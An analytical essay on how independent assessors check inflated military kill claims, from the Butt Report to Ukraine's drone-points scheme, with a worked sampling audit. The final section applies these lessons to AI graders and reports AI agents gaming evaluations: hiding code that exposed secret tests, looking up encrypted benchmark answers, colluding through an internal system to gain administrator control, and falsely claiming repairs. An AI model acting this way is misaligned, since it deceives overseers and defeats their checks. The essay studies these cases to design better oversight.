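The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993) took D'Olier's project as its model and quotes his promise to eliminate "any preconceived theories or dogmas". Donald Rice, the Secretary of the Air Force, conceived and funded the survey. Civilians who worked only temporarily for the Air Force ran most of the survey's task forces. A committee of scholars, officials and retired officers from three services reviewed the work. Its chairman, Paul Nitze, had helped to lead D'Olier's Second World War survey.

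| Assessment | Who paid and promoted the assessors? | Who chose what they inspected? | Who set the criteria, and when? | Who could withhold the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butt Report | The War Cabinet's civil service | Butt, but squadrons chose which crews had cameras | Butt and Cherwell, apparently after the raids | Churchill's government, but not Bomber Command |
| Strategic Bombing Survey | The War Department, under civilian directors | The survey's own divisions | The directors, with advice from the air forces, late in the war | The government, which published most of the reports |
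| Gulf War Air Power Survey | The Air Force, partly through temporary posts | The survey's task forces, without Iraqi records | The task forces, after the war | The Defense Department, which removed secret passages |
| Kosovo ground survey | NATO's member forces | Mainly the pilots, through their list of reported hits | NATO commanders, who excluded validation of claims | NATO commanders, who kept the draft secret |

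The Gulf War Air Power Survey's funding looks like a weakness, since the Air Force paid for an assessment of its own war. Other arrangements partly made up for this. The authors were free to interpret the evidence as they saw it, and some task forces reached conflicting conclusions. Officials marked the places where they removed passages for security reasons, so readers can tell that something is missing. The best evidence of independence is that the survey confirmed none of the aircrews' claims to have destroyed mobile launchers, a result the Air Force is unlikely to have wanted.

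The Kosovo survey was the least independent of the four. The surveyors may have been honest, but they were serving officers working for a commander with a stake in the result.

### Rules for checking claims

Assessors should inspect sites early. In Kosovo, surveyors reached some sites too late to be sure whether the Serbs had towed tanks away. If nobody can reach the sites during the fighting, staff can at least store dated photographs of each one for later inspectors.

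An independent assessment also needs a definition of success written before the first attack. The US Army set its final definitions of a Patriot kill in its postwar assessments. With a written rule in January 1991, crews would have known what evidence to save, and scorers could not have decided afterwards that a lack of reported damage counted as a kill.

The dispute over Butt's cameras shows why the sample should be random. Saundby and Harris could disagree about whether the cameras had gone to the worst crews or the best because nobody had assigned them at random. Doing so would have taken little effort and removed the strongest objection to the report.

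An auditor who visits only the places where crews claimed a success can lower the total but not raise it. The surveyors in Kosovo worked mainly from the pilots' reported hits. If a pilot had destroyed a gun under cloud and reported a miss, the surveyors would have had no reason to go there. Visiting some of the reported misses would have indicated how many kills the crews had overlooked and made the assessment fairer to the air forces.

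Without visiting any sites, analysts could see that the total claimed for trucks in Laos was implausible, because it was several times the estimated size of the enemy's fleet. Comparing claims with the enemy's estimated stock can't show which claims are false, and the estimate may be wrong, but the comparison takes little effort and the crews have no control over the estimate.

Finally, assessors should publish the share of claims they could neither confirm nor refute. NATO did this for Kosovo, where a third of the claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns remained unconfirmed. The Army's Patriot scorers had no such category, which made their results look more certain than they were.

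### An audit of sixty claims

Checking every claim is often impossible, but a small random sample can give a usable estimate. Suppose crews have claimed 1,000 destroyed vehicles. An auditor picks 60 claims at random, inspects all 60 sites and confirms 24 of the claims. That is 40 per cent of the sample, so the best estimate for the whole list is 400 destroyed vehicles.

Another draw would have produced a somewhat different number. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a sample from a limited list is

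√[p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)]

Here p is the share that held up (0.4), n is the sample size (60) and N is the number of claims (1,000). The second fraction corrects slightly for the auditor having already seen 6 per cent of the list. The standard error is about 0.061. A 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors, or 12 percentage points, either way, so the number of valid claims is probably between about 280 and 520.

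The range is wide, but it is enough to reject the total of 1,000. To halve its width, the auditor would have to inspect about 204 sites instead of 60.

The calculation works only if the sites were chosen at random. If staff picked the 60 claims with the best video and 48 held up, the same arithmetic would give an estimate of 800. Inspecting more claims picked this way would narrow the range around that estimate without correcting the bias.

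Unresolved cases can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the auditor finds 24 valid claims and 21 false ones, but can't check the other 15 because the enemy has cleared the sites. If all 15 were false, the estimate is still 400. If all were true, 39 of the 60 claims are valid and the estimate is 650. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range to about 280 to 770.

The auditor can treat reported failures in the same way. If crews also reported 2,000 failed attacks, and 3 of 100 randomly chosen failures turn out to be real kills, then crews overlooked about 60. That estimate is much rougher, with a range of about 12 to 170, because it depends on only three cases. Still, it shows that the overlooked kills probably don't make up for the 600 false claims. (All the figures in this audit are invented.)

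### When outside assessors fail

People outside the reporting unit may have interests of their own. In Japan, naval and air officers on the Strategic Bombing Survey fought over which service's aircraft deserved credit for the victory. An army that checks an air force's claims has a useful incentive to look hard for errors, but it may lose interest once the count is low.

The US Army sponsored the study of Kosovo by Nardulli and colleagues. They recommended that commanders routinely appoint a land commander in operations against enemy ground forces, even if they expect to send few troops. They also wanted a new Army cell to develop options for using ground forces in a crisis. These may be good ideas, but they also suited the sponsor. However, Nardulli and colleagues called the campaign a clear victory and accepted that political limits had left NATO with only an air operation. An Air Force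 office helped them obtain Air Force mission data, so their criticism did not depend only on Army records. Their findings are more believable because RAND's study for the Air Force reached a similar conclusion about the attacks on Yugoslav troops.

Outsiders also tend to arrive late. A squadron's intelligence officer sees the video the same night, but a commission first needs a mandate, staff and safe access. One solution is for insiders to record and preserve the evidence immediately, including evidence of failures, and for outsiders to judge it later. This works only if the insiders cannot choose what to keep. Most Patriot engagements in 1991 left no digital recording, and later reviewers could not replace the missing data.

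Pressure from above is harder to prove. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated them. Days later, details of an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency leaked. According to *Smijenjen američki general zbog izvještaja o Iranu koji je naljutio Trampa*, a version of a CNN report in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, the agency had concluded that the strikes set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. This contradicted Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

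Officials replied that the assessment was preliminary and that the agency had expressed low confidence in it. The CIA director said new intelligence indicated damage that would take years to repair. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked the press coverage but, according to Avaz, gave no direct evidence that the sites were destroyed.

Part of this dispute was about whether to measure physical damage or delay to the programme. Bombs can wreck an enrichment hall without touching uranium that workers have moved elsewhere, so severe damage might delay the programme only briefly. An assessment made within days was also bound to be uncertain, which was a good reason to revise it but not to assume it was wrong.

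In August 2025 a senior defence official confirmed that Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse was no longer the agency's director, as CBS News' *Three-star general Jeffrey Kruse ousted as Defense Intelligence Agency director* (2025) reported. Avaz's headline attributes his removal to the Iran assessment. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because other senior officers and intelligence officials were leaving too. The Air Force's chief of staff had announced that week that he would retire two years early.

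The removal may affect later assessments whatever the reason for it. An analyst who believes Kruse lost his post over an unwelcome estimate has a reason to soften the next one. The agency is poorly protected against this pressure because the Defense Secretary oversees the forces that drop the bombs and could also remove the official whose staff assessed the damage. The head of GAO, the congressional audit office that reviewed the Gulf air campaign, serves a fifteen-year term, and no Defense Secretary can dismiss him.

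### Points for kills in Ukraine

Ukraine has tied rewards to verified results. In a scheme it expanded in 2025, a drone unit uploads video of a strike and staff outside the unit check it. The unit then earns points to spend on drones and other equipment through an online marketplace called Brave1. In the spring of 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points, damaging one earned 20 and killing a soldier earned 6. Officials later raised the award for killing a soldier to 12.

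This is a much better check than the American body count in Vietnam because the verifiers do not work for the unit's commander, the government sets the points in advance, and a unit without video gets no points. It also awards 40 points for destruction and 20 for damage, a distinction that NATO's "successful strikes" did not make.

But the unit still chooses which videos to send. If verifiers see only apparent successes, they can count kills but cannot work out how often attacks fail. An attacking drone's video also ends at impact, so evidence of damage usually has to come from a second drone, which may belong to the same unit. The video may show a soldier fall without showing whether he died.

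Even with perfectly accurate video, a reward system could encourage the wrong work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people neglect tasks that earn nothing. A crew might pass over an important target in fog for a minor one it can film, or hit an abandoned vehicle again because the fire shows up well on camera. Ukrainian soldiers have complained about attacks on disabled vehicles and about units claiming each other's hits. Successful units can also buy more drones and use them to earn more points, even if a quieter part of the front needs the drones more.

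Ukrainian officials deliberately use points to steer behaviour. They raised the points for infantry targets when they wanted more attacks on infantry, and later extended the scheme to work such as reconnaissance and supply. Rewarding these tasks makes units less likely to neglect them, but someone then has to define what counts as a good reconnaissance flight and verify that each one qualifies. An outside auditor could measure the error in the kill count by comparing a random sample of the accepted videos with later images of the same places.

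### Separating the grader from the agent

The developer of an AI agent usually pays for the grader, chooses the tasks, writes the criteria and decides what to publish. By the four tests, this arrangement is closer to the Kosovo survey than to Butt's. But a developer can separate the grader from the agent in ways that no army could separate an assessor from a pilot.

A grader should examine the work, not the agent's description of it. When an agent claimed to have repaired 80 files after opening 11, a program could have shown the claim was false by comparing it with the log of opened files. For a programming task, a grader can run the tests on a clean copy of the software that the agent never had permission to change.

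The agent must also have no access to the grader. Rogero lists several cases in which models got around this separation or tried to. In its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed a task's secret tests. On BrowseComp, a web-research test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the encrypted answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. The company noticed only when the system crashed.

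Developers should keep some checks out of training, because an agent can learn to satisfy a check, or to hide its reasoning from a monitor, without doing the work. But developers who never train against bad behaviour lose a way to reduce it. According to Rogero, Alibaba's Qwen team found that penalising particular activity patterns during training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A sensible compromise is to train on some checks and reserve others for measurement.

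Even a reserved check becomes less independent with repeated use. A developer who tests 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the best score has selected for whatever raises that score, including errors in the check. The developer needs a fresh check to find out how good the chosen version is.

A grader built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors. The developer can measure how often two graders miss the same errors by planting reports he knows are false. Suppose he plants 100 and the first grader accepts 20. If the second grader accepts 16 of those 20, it adds little, because it catches only four of the false reports that the first one missed. A grader from another company may do better, and a simple program that looks up a database entry has different weaknesses from any model.

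Some evidence suggests that separate checks reduce false success. According to Rogero, researchers generally agree that agents exploit tests less when the tests are harder to exploit. In the DeepSeek v4 Pro experiment, the agent stopped making one kind of false report when it learned that an automatic test was working again, but it continued to make another kind. Neither result shows how much a separate grader would reduce false reports in ordinary use.

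An audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, shows how much a second check can change a score. Cursor had a model review 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 attempting SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. The reviewer judged that in 63 per cent of the successful cases the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out, Rogero reports. If that is right, only 37 of every 100 passes demonstrated the skill the test was meant to measure. The code in the other 63 may still have worked, so the problem was mostly false evidence of ability rather than false reports to a user. The reviewer was also a model, so its verdicts need checking too.

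Stricter separation needs continual upkeep. When the Qwen team blocked the commands its agents were using to reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agents tried others. Rogero also cites the team's warning that agents may become able to produce work faster than anyone can reliably verify it.

A random audit takes less reviewer time than a full check but catches few individual errors. If an agent completes 1,000 jobs a day and a person needs half an hour to check each one, checking them all would take 500 hours, while checking 60 would take 30. The smaller audit would give the developer a fair idea of the agent's false-claim rate. But if 100 of the day's reports were false, the reviewer would on average see 6 of them, and the other 94 would reach users.
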